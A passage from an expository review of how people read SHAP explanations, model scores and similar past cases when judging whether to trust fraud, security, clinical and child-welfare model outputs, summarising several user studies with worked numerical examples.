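An odd contribution lowers the chance that the flag is right from 40% to about 31%, and the absence of one raises it to about 46%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{odd})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{odd})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{odd}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{odd}\mid\text{false})}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.30}{0.45}\approx 0.44$$

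If odd contributions were equally common in true and false positives, the last fraction would be 1, and the reviewer would learn nothing from an odd contribution. If they were more common in true positives, an odd contribution would be a reason to trust the flag. This could happen in fraud detection, because fraudulent payments are often unusual.

Whether an odd contribution should change the reviewer's decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a fraud and blocking an honest payment are equally bad, the reviewer should reject all of these flags, since even those without an odd contribution are more likely to be wrong than right. If missing a fraud is twice as bad, it makes sense to accept any flag with more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The reviewer would then accept flags without an odd contribution (46%) and reject those with one (31%).

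This calculation can contradict the simple adjustment. Discounting the capital gain raises the estimate to 0.70, but if odd contributions are a sign that the model is unreliable for that case, the estimate should fall. To resolve this, the reader needs to know how earlier flags with a similar odd bar turned out, which more thought about capital gains won't reveal. Those flags should preferably have similar scores, because otherwise the odd bar might add no information beyond the score.

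### What researchers have measured

The alert-processing experiments do not supply these rates. Weerts and colleagues measured how well SHAP matched people's intuition for each case, but did not report the results separately for right and wrong flags. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023) notes that many clinicians expect correct explanations to go with more accurate predictions, but that nobody had verified this. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) had three radiologists rate explanations of chest X-rays separately from the model's advice, because an explanation can be mostly wrong when the advice is right, and vice versa.

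*VisFIS* (2022) found the strongest relationship between the plausibility of explanations and the accuracy of answers, using about four million answers that models gave to questions about computer-generated scenes. An explanation counted as plausible if it ranked the objects in the scene much as a human explanation did. When explanations were highly faithful to the model, answers with the most plausible explanations were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least plausible about 12.5% of the time. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

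These results are encouraging for readers who discount odd explanations, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew which objects each question was about, whereas nobody has a list of the features that should matter for a particular payment. Many of the answers also came from test data with a deliberately altered mix of questions. The models were much less accurate on this data, which may have widened the gap.

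The result was weaker for medical images. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested 16 methods of showing which parts of a brain scan had influenced a model that graded tumours. Three of the methods used Shapley values. The researchers scored each heatmap by how well it picked out the tumour on the most important types of scan. For 12 methods, including those three, the scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions. But the two sets of scores overlapped so much that the researchers doubted whether a doctor could use them to spot an error.

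Jin and colleagues also asked six neurosurgeons to rate how plausible the heatmaps were, and their ratings barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An explanation that looks odd to one expert may look fine to another, which matters for any attempt to measure the rates. The researchers observed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap showed exactly how the model worked, and so accepted or rejected the model's suggestion based on how plausible the heatmap looked.

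The size of contributions is not a dependable sign of error either. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) compared two models that flag biased news writing. In one, words had larger SHAP values on average in false positives than in true positives, while in the other, correct predictions had the larger values. A reviewer who learned from the first model to distrust large values would tend to doubt the second model's correct predictions.

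*Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* compared experts' agreement with a model's explanations across six measures of heart disease. The experts agreed least with the explanations for a measure on which the model made larger errors than they did. With only six measures, this could easily be due to chance, and it isn't evidence about individual patients.

*Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods* (2022) reports results for 105 security alerts, although the method was not SHAP and no person judged the explanations. The system learned general descriptions of suspicious events and checked whether any of them fitted each alert. A description fitted all 64 true positives but only 14 of the 41 false positives. Alerts with a fitting description were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for all alerts, and the 27 alerts without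 one were all false positives. A stricter filter removed 93% of the false positives but also 39% of the true positives. A security team would need to repeat this test on far more than 105 alerts before ignoring any alerts on this basis.

### Three ways to override a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people decide that a model is wrong. Their 26 participants, most with machine learning experience, thought aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions an online biography described. After five practice cases with feedback, they judged 16 cases without the model, then judged the same cases again with its prediction and an explanation.

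For half of these cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed, as calculated by LIME. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases in the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the model got wrong, so it was right only 62.5% of the time.

Participants drew on their intuition about the outcome, about features and about the limitations of AI, and each could lead them to override the model:

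- **The outcome.** Some participants had a strong opinion about the answer and ignored the model when it disagreed. One saw that the person was a truck driver, believed that such drivers earn good money, and rejected the prediction.
- **Features.** Participants compared the explanation with their own beliefs about what mattered, and treated anything they disagreed with as evidence against the prediction. This is the discounting inference.
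- **The limitations of AI.** Participants looked for signs that this particular prediction was unreliable, such as wrong predictions for both similar cases. Some also discounted predictions that seemed to depend on gender, because they knew that models can be biased.

Participants had intuitions about more than the sign of a feature's contribution. One agreed that age was important but was "surprised by the magnitude". Others combined features, for example by working out someone's career stage from their age, education and job, and then objected that the model had given age too little weight.

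The contributions did not improve accuracy significantly, but the similar cases seem to have helped:

| Task | No model | With contributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

With similar cases, participants were more accurate than the model or people working alone. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Chen and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because the study was small.

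Their detailed counts show where the difference arose. Here the two tasks are added together:

| Model's prediction | Participant's first answer | Right at the end, with contributions | Right at the end, with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 13 of 31 | 24 of 38 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 of 47 | 10 of 40 |
| Right | Right | 89 of 95 | 88 of 88 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 of 35 | 26 of 42 |

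The first row shows that participants who were shown contributions gave up a correct answer in 18 of the 31 cases where the model disagreed with them. They often had only a weak opinion about the case, or found the explanation reasonable after looking at a few of its features. In four of the biography cases, they followed the model even though they disagreed with the explanation.

Discounting the model could help or harm. In the second row, participants who saw contributions corrected a mistake they shared with the model in three cases, each time because they disagreed with the weights. But in six cases in the third row, participants abandoned an answer that they and the model had both got right, mainly because they objected to something in the explanation. One objection was minor: "the weight for occupation is not high enough". There are too few cases to show whether discounting does more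 harm than good, especially as it also helped some participants in the first row keep a correct answer.

The same counts contain a useful warning sign that participants nearly always missed. Chen and colleagues identified explanations in which the positive and negative contributions almost cancelled out. These accompanied 41 of the 78 wrong predictions that participants saw with contributions (53%), but only 23 of the 130 right ones (18%). This difference is bigger than the one in the invented calculation, but the 208 judgements are not independent because participants saw many of the same cases. A near-tie probably means much the same as a score close to the cut-off, which this display did not show.

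Similar cases had a more obvious warning sign, which was that the model had been wrong about both of them. This happened in 23 of the 78 judgements where the model's prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants readily noticed this and usually overrode the model. About as many people preferred the contributions (11) as the similar cases (10), though 7 of the 11 who preferred contributions had been more accurate with similar cases.

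The study used LIME, and its participants had no special expertise in pay or professions, so fraud analysts with SHAP charts might do better. To find out whether a group's suspicions are worth acting on, Chen and colleagues suggest having the intended users rate how reasonable explanations are and then comparing the ratings with the model's errors. A bank could do this with old alerts whose outcomes it knows, as long as the analysts rate the charts without seeing those outcomes. If several analysts rated each chart, the bank would also learn whether they agree on what looks odd.

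## Weighing contributions against the score and similar cases

Many reviewers, unlike the participants in Chen and colleagues' study, see the model's score beside the chart and have to decide how much weight to give each.

In the first experiment by Weerts and colleagues, groups cited the score more often than anything except feature values. This makes sense because a score of 0.62 takes a second to read and seems to be the answer to the reviewer's question of how likely the person is to earn more than $50,000, while a contribution concerns only one feature. Because the contributions add up to the score, a reader may well see them as the working and the score as the conclusion.

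### Counting the same evidence twice

SHAP contributions add up to the difference between the score and the base value, so long positive bars don't give a reason to accept a flag that is separate from the high score. In the invented income model, the base value is 0.24 for everyone, so the contributions for anyone who scores 0.62 must sum to +0.38, whether the flag is right or wrong.

Odds show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the model is well calibrated, so that 24% of people in the background data earn more than $50,000. The features of this case then raise the odds of a high income by a factor of about 5.2:

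$$\frac{0.24}{0.76}\times 5.17\approx\frac{0.62}{0.38}\approx 1.63$$

A reader who treats the bars as new evidence of the same strength multiplies the odds by 5.17 again and gets about 8.4, or a probability of 0.89. Few people would do this arithmetic, but someone who thinks "the model gives 62%, and the degree and the marriage point to a high income too" also counts the same evidence twice.

The pattern of the bars can still be useful. Two people might both score 0.62, one mainly because of education and the other mainly because of marital status. Flags based mainly on marital status may have been wrong more often, but as with odd contributions, only the outcomes of past cases can show whether they were.

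### Why the score separates flagged cases poorly

The score may be poorly calibrated, or may become so as fraudsters change their methods. Even a well-calibrated score is less useful in a review queue than across all cases, because the model has already used it to choose which cases go into the queue.

The table shows 10,000 invented cases. The scores are perfectly calibrated, and the model flags anything above 0.5.

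| Score | Cases | Positive | Negative | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 | No |
| 0.20 | 600 | 120 | 480 | No |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 80 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 120 | 84 | 36 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 80 | 64 | 16 | Yes |

If someone picks one positive and one negative case at random from all 10,000, the positive case has the higher score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. If they pick both from the 400 flagged cases, this falls to about 59% (chance is 50%), because most of the easy comparisons are gone.

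Every flagged case in this example is more likely to be positive than negative. A reviewer who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad would therefore accept every flag based on the score and be right 67% of the time. To do better, the reviewer needs evidence that separates correct flags from incorrect ones with similar scores.

### Confidence and SHAP in the same task

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested whether a score or a SHAP chart helps people decide when to follow a model. Their 72 online participants predicted whether people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000. For each person, they saw the values of eight features and, beside each value, how many out of ten people with that value had a high income. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more. They gave their own answer first,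 then saw information from the model and chose between their answer and the model's. They earned five cents for each correct answer and lost two for each wrong one.

Half the participants saw the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. The screen showed this as the number of times in ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these figures matched the outcomes. They also drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw many more uncertain predictions than they would have with random sampling.

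Participants who saw the model's confidence followed the model more often when confidence was high, especially above 80%. Those who didn't see it followed the model about equally often at every confidence level. The researchers call this better trust calibration, meaning that people's trust varied with the model's reliability.

Accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with its predictions already, so their extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people tended to find the case hard too, and their own answers were no better than the model's.

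For half the participants, the researchers left the person's marital status out of the model and pointed out that participants had this extra fact. This made no significant difference to how often they followed the model. But including marital status raised the model's accuracy only from 83% to 84%, so knowing it gave participants little advantage. A fraud analyst who can phone the customer can add much more information.

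In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a SHAP chart with the prediction but no confidence figure. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the confidence and one that had seen only the prediction. The SHAP group followed the model about equally often at every confidence level, much like the prediction-only group. The SHAP group also followed it significantly less often than the group that saw the confidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups.

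Participants could have worked out the confidence by adding up the bars. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this wasn't obvious to people without training, who may have looked only at whether the top features made sense. In both of the paper's low-confidence charts, marital status was the main reason for predicting high income. That is a sensible reason, but the researchers point out that it would also appear in many charts for confident predictions.

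With only nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of SHAP on accuracy. The researchers also never presented SHAP and the confidence together, so the experiment cannot show how people combine them.

### Newer comparisons of confidence and explanations

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) tested SHAP contributions shown together with the model's prediction and confidence. Its 288 participants decided whether to approve eight loan applications, after eight practice cases with feedback. One group worked without a model. Another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw the same information plus one kind of explanation, and one of these groups saw a chart of SHAP contributions.

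High confidence made people much more likely to follow the model, and the explanations did not significantly change that effect. People also found the high-confidence cases easier. SHAP's effect on accuracy was positive but not significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.035).

The model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy in the cases the researchers selected. The model was right about two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants followed the model about 84% of the time when its confidence was high and 61% when it was low, based on averages of the published results for each case. The practice cases had the same mix, so participants had already had a chance to see that the model could be wrong when its confidence was high. In the worst case, the model confidently recommended a loan that should have been refused,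 and only 15% of participants refused it.

Cau and Spano tried to recalibrate the model's probabilities, but the methods did not help overall, so they used the original probabilities. They name the uncalibrated confidence as a limitation, but it also lets the study show that people follow a confident model even when its confidence is unreliable.

Overall, participants who saw explanations ranked the applicant's details as mattering most to them, followed by the explanation and then the information about the model. On high-confidence cases, they ranked the information about the model above the explanation. These rankings cover all four kinds of explanation, so they may not hold for SHAP alone.

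A model's confidence scores can also mislead experts. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 healthcare professionals, mostly radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with a model's help. High confidence scores increased their trust but led them to over-rely on the model, which made their diagnoses less accurate. When the scores were low, they agreed with the model less often and took longer.

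Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results compared with a displayed score. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and others with more than 1,500 participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, including wrong ones, but did not significantly improve performance over confidence scores alone.

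Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that whether explanations helped depended on the task. They chose questions so that the model was right 60% of the time. On visual puzzles, people who saw the model's probability for each answer were right 60.5% of the time, not significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction or its prediction with an explanation. On logic questions, people with explanations written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw probabilities. One possible reason is that readers can check a written argument against the question step by step, whereas a SHAP chart gives them no argument to check.

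The score does not always have the most influence, either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### What similar cases add

Suppose a reviewer looks up the 20 past cases most like the flagged one and finds that 12 were positive. This suggests that the flagged case has about a 60% chance of being positive. The reviewer can also use the outcomes to check how often the model was right about such cases, which SHAP contributions can't show.

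The benefit of similar cases depends on seeing their true outcomes. One group in the study by Cau and Spano saw the three most similar loan applications with the model's prediction for each, but not the true outcome. These examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or effort. Readers could use them to see that the model was consistent, but not whether it was right. In the study by Chen and colleagues, where similar cases did seem to help, participants also saw the true answers.

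Choosing better examples may help too. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) introduced a method that uses feature importance to choose which examples to show. The method made non-experts better at detecting the model's errors without reducing their confidence in its correct answers.

### A display of similar alerts

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* describes a display of similar cases that Weerts and colleagues tested with analysts at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. The software finds the past cases with known outcomes that are most similar to the flagged one and draws them as points around it. More similar cases are closer together, and each point's colour shows its outcome. Analysts choose how many similar cases to see, and the screen also shows the score and the SHAP contributions.

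The researchers tried several definitions of similarity, all based on the distance

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(a_j-b_j)^2}$$

The simplest version compares feature values and gives each feature the same weight $w_j$. Another version compares the SHAP contributions instead. Two more compare feature values but give more weight to features with large contributions, one using the average contribution and the other using the contribution in the flagged case.

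The researchers thought contributions might work better because a model can treat two almost identical cases very differently. In an invented example, a fraud model starts each score at 0.10, then adds 0.50 if the payment is above $10,000 and 0.20 if the account is less than a year old. In the background data, 20% of payments are above $10,000 and 10% come from new accounts, so the base value is 0.22.

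| Payment | Amount | Account age | Contribution of amount | Contribution of account age | Score | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | $10,200 | 5 years | +0.40 | −0.02 | 0.60 | Unknown |
| A | $9,900 | 5 years | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.10 | Honest |
| B | $18,000 | 12 years | +0.40 | −0.02 | 0.60 | Fraud |
| C | $10,500 | 10 months | +0.40 | +0.18 | 0.80 | Fraud |

Dividing the amounts by $5,000 and the ages by five years puts the feature values on a similar scale. Payment A is then the closest to the flagged payment, at a distance of 0.06, followed by C at 0.84 and B at 2.10. Comparing contributions instead reverses the order, with B at 0, C at 0.20 and A at 0.50. A reviewer who looks only at the nearest neighbour would see an honest payment with the first measure and a fraud with the second.

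The best neighbour for comparison depends on whether the $10,000 line matters in real life. If, for example, the bank asks for extra identification above that amount and this changes who makes such payments, payment A is a poor comparison despite the tiny difference in amount. If the line is an accident of the training data, A is probably the best comparison of the three.

### Neighbours as a check on the score

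Because contributions add up, neighbours with similar contributions also have similar scores. With $m$ features, the scores of two cases at distance $d_S$ by contributions can differ by at most

$$|f(a)-f(b)|\le\sqrt{m}\,d_S$$

For example, with five features and a distance of 0.05, the scores differ by at most 0.12. The outcomes of these neighbours therefore show whether the score is well calibrated for cases with similar scores and similar SHAP contributions.

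If the flagged payment scores 0.60 and 12 of its 20 neighbours were frauds, the score is probably about right and the reviewer's estimate should stay near 0.60. Raising the estimate because the two figures match would again count the same evidence twice. If only 5 of the 20 were frauds, the score is probably too high for this kind of payment.

### The simulated test and the bank's analysts

The researchers first tested the display without people. They trained random forests on the Adult data, two other public datasets and a real set of fraud data from the bank. For each new alert, they assumed that an analyst would estimate the chance of a true positive from the neighbours' outcomes and give closer neighbours more weight:

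$$c=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j/d_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1/d_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of neighbours, $d_j$ is the distance to neighbour $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if that neighbour was positive and 0 if not. In the invented example, the estimate is about 9% when the distances use feature values. When they use contributions, the distance to B is zero and has to be replaced with a small number. If that number is 0.01, the estimate is about 98%.

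The researchers then ranked the alerts by these estimates and by the model's score, and measured how well each ranking put true positives ahead of false positives. They included only flagged cases, so the comparison reflects the score's limited usefulness in a queue. Only the order of the alerts mattered, so the neighbour-based estimates could not do better just because the model's scores were all too high or too low.

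On three of the four datasets, including the bank's, the neighbours usually gave a better ranking than the score. On the Adult data they were worse, except for a narrow range of $k$. Distances based on contributions worked best on every dataset but one. An analyst who counted outcomes and ignored the distances would have done worst on all four.

These results describe an ideal reader who weighs up to 500 neighbours by a formula. The past cases also included the model's training data, so the score already reflected many of the same outcomes. Cases that the bank resolved after the model was trained would be more independent evidence.

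Four fraud analysts then tried the display while thinking aloud. They rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average and its ease of use similarly high. The researchers report that the display made analysts' intuitions about which fraud-detection rules to trust more concrete. They expect it to help most with cases where an analyst has no strong intuition yet. They did not measure whether analysts made better decisions with the display, and analysts may have liked it partly because it matched their intuitions.

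### When similar cases mislead

A few neighbours are weak evidence. If 3 of 5 similar cases were frauds, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 95%. For 12 of 20 it is about 36% to 81%, and for 60 of 100 about 50% to 70%. On two of the datasets, the simulated analyst needed roughly 20 neighbours to do better than the score. But adding neighbours brings in less similar cases, so no single number suits every problem.

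The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. Analysts inspect only flagged cases, so a fraud that the model missed may stay on file as an honest payment. Payment A scored 0.10, so nobody reviewed it, and its "honest" label may only mean that nobody complained. Conversely, if the bank records blocked payments as frauds without checking them, it will mislabel some honest payments, and later reviewers will be more inclined to block similar ones. The researchers recommend using a separate colour for cases whose outcome nobody has verified. They also suggest showing how old each case is, because fraud schemes change.

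Sampling can also distort the fraud rate among similar cases. Suppose 10% of payments of a certain kind are frauds, but the bank saves space by keeping every fraud and only one in ten honest payments. Out of 100 such payments, the files will contain 10 frauds and 9 honest payments. A reviewer who estimates the risk by counting similar cases in the files would put it at 53%, more than five times the true figure.

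A similarity measure based on contributions also misses differences that the model's inputs don't capture. Suppose half of the large payments that the invented model flags go to new recipients and 90% of these are frauds, while the other half go to regular recipients and 30% are frauds. The model has no information about the recipient, so it gives both kinds of payment the same contributions. A risk estimate based on the neighbours would be 60% for every such payment. A reviewer could estimate the risk much better by checking the recipient, or by using a display that included the recipient when comparing cases.

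Comparing cases by feature values can also mislead, because irrelevant features can make two similar cases look far apart. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) suggests looking at the neighbours of cases where a nearest-neighbour method went wrong and asking why their outcomes were different. A bank could do this before giving analysts the display. It could also show both kinds of neighbour. If they disagree, as they do for the $10,200 payment, the reviewer knows to ask whether there is a good reason for the model to treat that payment so differently from one of $9,900.

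## How clinicians, security analysts and other professionals use SHAP

Professionals can often bring in evidence that the model didn't have, for example by checking the recipient of a payment. They also know more about their field than the students and online participants in most of the experiments so far. Both advantages should matter most when a feature's SHAP contribution is surprising. A professional can then check the record, supply context that the model lacks, dismiss the model, or decide without the SHAP chart.

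The evidence on how professionals choose comes from small groups of security analysts, intensive-care clinicians, child welfare screeners and legal experts. Much of it is what they said in interviews or while thinking aloud, which may differ from what they do at work.

### Evidence that the model never saw

Analysts in a security operations centre monitor an organisation's networks and investigate alerts about possible attacks. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues observed five junior analysts at a commercial centre who worked without SHAP. The analysts thought aloud during 400 investigations of 200 different alerts, 22 of which came from attacks the researchers had staged.

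The researchers distinguish four kinds of information that an analyst can use:

- whether the alert is relevant to the customer at all
- related alerts, including earlier ones of the same type
- how the customer's own computer has been behaving
- evidence of the attack itself, including any sign that it succeeded

In an earlier evaluation, analysts who worked through these in order had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly. For someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that means being right about 80% of the time. Yet the analysts in the field study often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. Professionals may therefore overlook facts that the model lacks, even when they have access to them.

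A SHAP chart can only cover information the model received. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations centre. In a warm-up discussion about what makes a good alert, participants asked for many things that a list of contributions would not normally include, including which machines belonged to the organisation, where the sensor sat in the network, what earlier investigations of similar alerts had found, and how accurate the rule or model that raised the alert had been in the past.

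Clinicians wanted outside evidence too. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to treat patients on a screen with advice from a model. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Eleven clinicians said, unprompted, that they would want to examine the patient, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. One said this would provide better data than the algorithm had. The study didn't allow such checks, so it doesn't show whether they would help clinicians settle a disagreement with the model correctly.

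In child welfare screening, some of the most important evidence may be in the written description of the alleged abuse. *Sibyl* describes work with 19 screeners in a Colorado county, who decide whether a report of possible abuse needs investigation. The paper's model uses 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and court involvement, to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The screeners also read the description and discuss the case as a team, usually for five to ten minutes.

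The screeners spend much of that time weighing risk factors against protective factors, such as a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children. Signed contributions suit this work, and the researchers concluded that contributions were the most useful of the five displays they built. But a protective factor that appears only in the written account would have no bar on the chart, so the screeners would have to consider it separately.

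A contribution may also seem irrelevant because the model predicts something slightly different from what the screener wants to know. This model predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years, whereas the screener has to decide whether to investigate now. A feature could help predict removal but be little help in judging whether today's report is true. The researchers list explanations as a remedy when people and a model disagree, but when the prediction isn't relevant to the decision, their remedy is to retrain the model to predict something else.

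### Unfamiliar features as leads

Eriksson and Grov showed their participants an alert about a network scan, in which an attacker probes a computer for ways in. One version came from a handwritten rule that counts suspicious packets. A similar alert came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. The SHAP table listed the three features with the highest scores:

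| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | "No next header" for IPv6 | 0.18 |
| Time to live, which limits how far a packet can travel | 254 | 0.14 |
| TCP window size announced by the sender | 0 | 0.09 |

One participant said that SHAP and LIME showed features they "never would have thought of checking" and expected to work faster by starting with the most important ones. Similarly, people who saw SHAP explanations in the alert-processing experiments mentioned some features more often. As a group, however, the participants saw no time advantage in either kind of alert. They thought the machine-learning alerts required more knowledge and were unsure how they could influence the model's future predictions.

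An unfamiliar feature is only a reason to investigate further. The neural network was trained on a public research dataset, so a time to live of 254 might be typical of real scans or only of the traffic in that dataset. An analyst could check by searching the organisation's own logs for that value. If thousands of harmless connections have it too, it is weak evidence of an attack on that network, however much it contributed to the prediction.

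All three contributions in the table were positive, so the interviews can't show how participants would have used one that lowered the score. Eriksson and Grov also covered only one type of attack at one organisation and did not measure whether anyone judged alerts more accurately.

The participants wanted to understand the model better, including how it worked overall. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to hide such details and adapt the explanations to what analysts already knew. The request makes sense because an analyst who sees an unfamiliar feature needs some idea of whether the model has learned a real pattern.

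### Agreement with experts and faithfulness to the model

A plausible explanation is not always faithful to the model, so a chart full of familiar features is not necessarily safer. If a model rates alerts mainly by port number, an explanation that omits the port and lists the analysts' favourite features would look better to them but be wrong about the model.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025), Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues measured agreement and faithfulness separately. They trained a neural network to sort alerts from a university's security centre into important and irrelevant ones. Analysts at the centre named five features they considered essential for this, including how often a rule fires per day and how similar an alert is to others. For 2,000 alerts, the researchers counted how many of these five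 features were among the top five in each explanation.

Faithfulness was measured as the correlation between the total contribution of random sets of features and the change in the model's output when those features were replaced with baseline values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two matched perfectly. Monotonicity measured whether the model's output changed consistently with the importance of the features. The results below include Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, two other methods for explaining neural networks. The second column converts the published percentages into numbers of features.

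| Method | Analysts' features in the top five | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 3.4 | 0.76 | 78% |
| LIME | 2.6 | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 2.4 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 0.18 | 74% |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures. Among the other three methods, those that agreed more with the analysts had a higher faithfulness correlation but scored worse on monotonicity. With only four methods and two conflicting measures of faithfulness, the results cannot show that agreement with analysts is a good substitute for testing the model.

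Kalakoti and colleagues nevertheless say that the "strong alignment" with the analysts' features validates the explanations. SHAP's alignment was moderate. On average, its top five included fewer than half of the analysts' features, though five picked at random from the 40 or so available would have matched only about 0.6 features.

Agreement could be better evidence if we knew that the model used the same features as the analysts. It may well have learned to, since people labelled the training data and the model matched their labels for 99.6% of the test alerts. But several features measure similar things, so a model can reach the same answers by relying on different ones. The analysts also gave one list for all alerts, so if a port number decided a particular case, a faithful explanation would score lower for including it.

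The same problem can arise when researchers choose an explanation method. Sivaraman and colleagues note that SHAP, applied to a tree-based model, gave more "clinically sensible" explanations than the alternatives they tried. Clinicians are therefore likely to like these explanations, but that doesn't show that they were the most accurate. If researchers keep only the methods whose results look sensible, a clinician's later approval is weaker evidence that the model is sound.

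### Clinicians who accepted part of the advice

The model in the sepsis study recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It has five levels for each, so it chooses among 25 combinations. Every clinician treated four patients, one in each of these conditions:

1. no advice from the model
2. a written recommendation
3. the recommendation and a SHAP chart of five features
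4. the recommendation and a chart of five possible treatments, showing the model's rating of each and how often clinicians had used it

This differs from alert processing because the model recommends an action and nobody knows the best one. The researchers also chose cases in which the model's recommendation differed from the most common treatment in the records, so clinicians had more reason to disagree with it than in typical cases.

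Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included a SHAP explanation than when it was only a written recommendation. They also rated it 1.08 points higher for improving their confidence in their own decision. Both differences were statistically significant, but the conditions always came in the same order, so part of the increase could have come from clinicians getting used to the model.

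The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. They chose the same overall treatment as the model about 42% of the time, whichever version of the advice they saw, compared with 33% without any advice. Each condition included only 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions.

From the think-aloud recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns. The last column comes from their counts of decisions made with advice.

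| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did | Decisions the advice did not influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment | 21 of 21 |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others | 18 of 36 |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the advice completely or not at all | 6 of 9 |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | 0 of 6 |

The advice did not influence 45 of the 72 decisions. Some of these still matched the model's recommendation, just as a third of the decisions without advice did. Counting matches therefore exaggerates how often people accept a model's advice. It can also miss partial acceptance. One clinician was willing to use the recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours to see whether they worked.

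Such a compromise may be wise, because it lets the clinician learn from the patient's response. It could also be worse than either complete plan if the two treatments work best together. The study can't determine which applies, since it had no correct answers to compare decisions with. The researchers instead used the majority choice of the senior doctors, which clinicians matched 63% of the time without advice and 50% with it. That difference was not significant, and the comparison favored decisions made without advice, because the researchers took the majority choice from those decisions.

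A bank analyst who is unsure about a flagged payment might hold it and call the customer without accepting or rejecting the model's prediction. Experiments that offer only "fraud" and "not fraud" as answers would miss this kind of response.

### Objections to claims the chart does not make

One clinician rejected the sepsis model's advice because of the contribution the SHAP chart listed for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function. The clinician could not see why a low value would favour fluids over vasopressors, which is a sensible medical question, but the chart did not include an answer.

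The model works in two steps. It assigns a patient with measurements $x$ to one of 750 groups of similar patients, called states, and then picks the treatment with the highest estimated value for that state:

$$x\longrightarrow s(x)\longrightarrow \arg\max_a Q\bigl(s(x),a\bigr)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the patient's state, $a$ is a treatment, and $Q$ is the model's estimate of how well that treatment works for patients in that state. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each state to predict which patients belonged to it, and used SHAP to explain these classifiers. The contribution of blood urea nitrogen therefore helped explain why the patient was in a particular state, but not why the model preferred fluids for that state.

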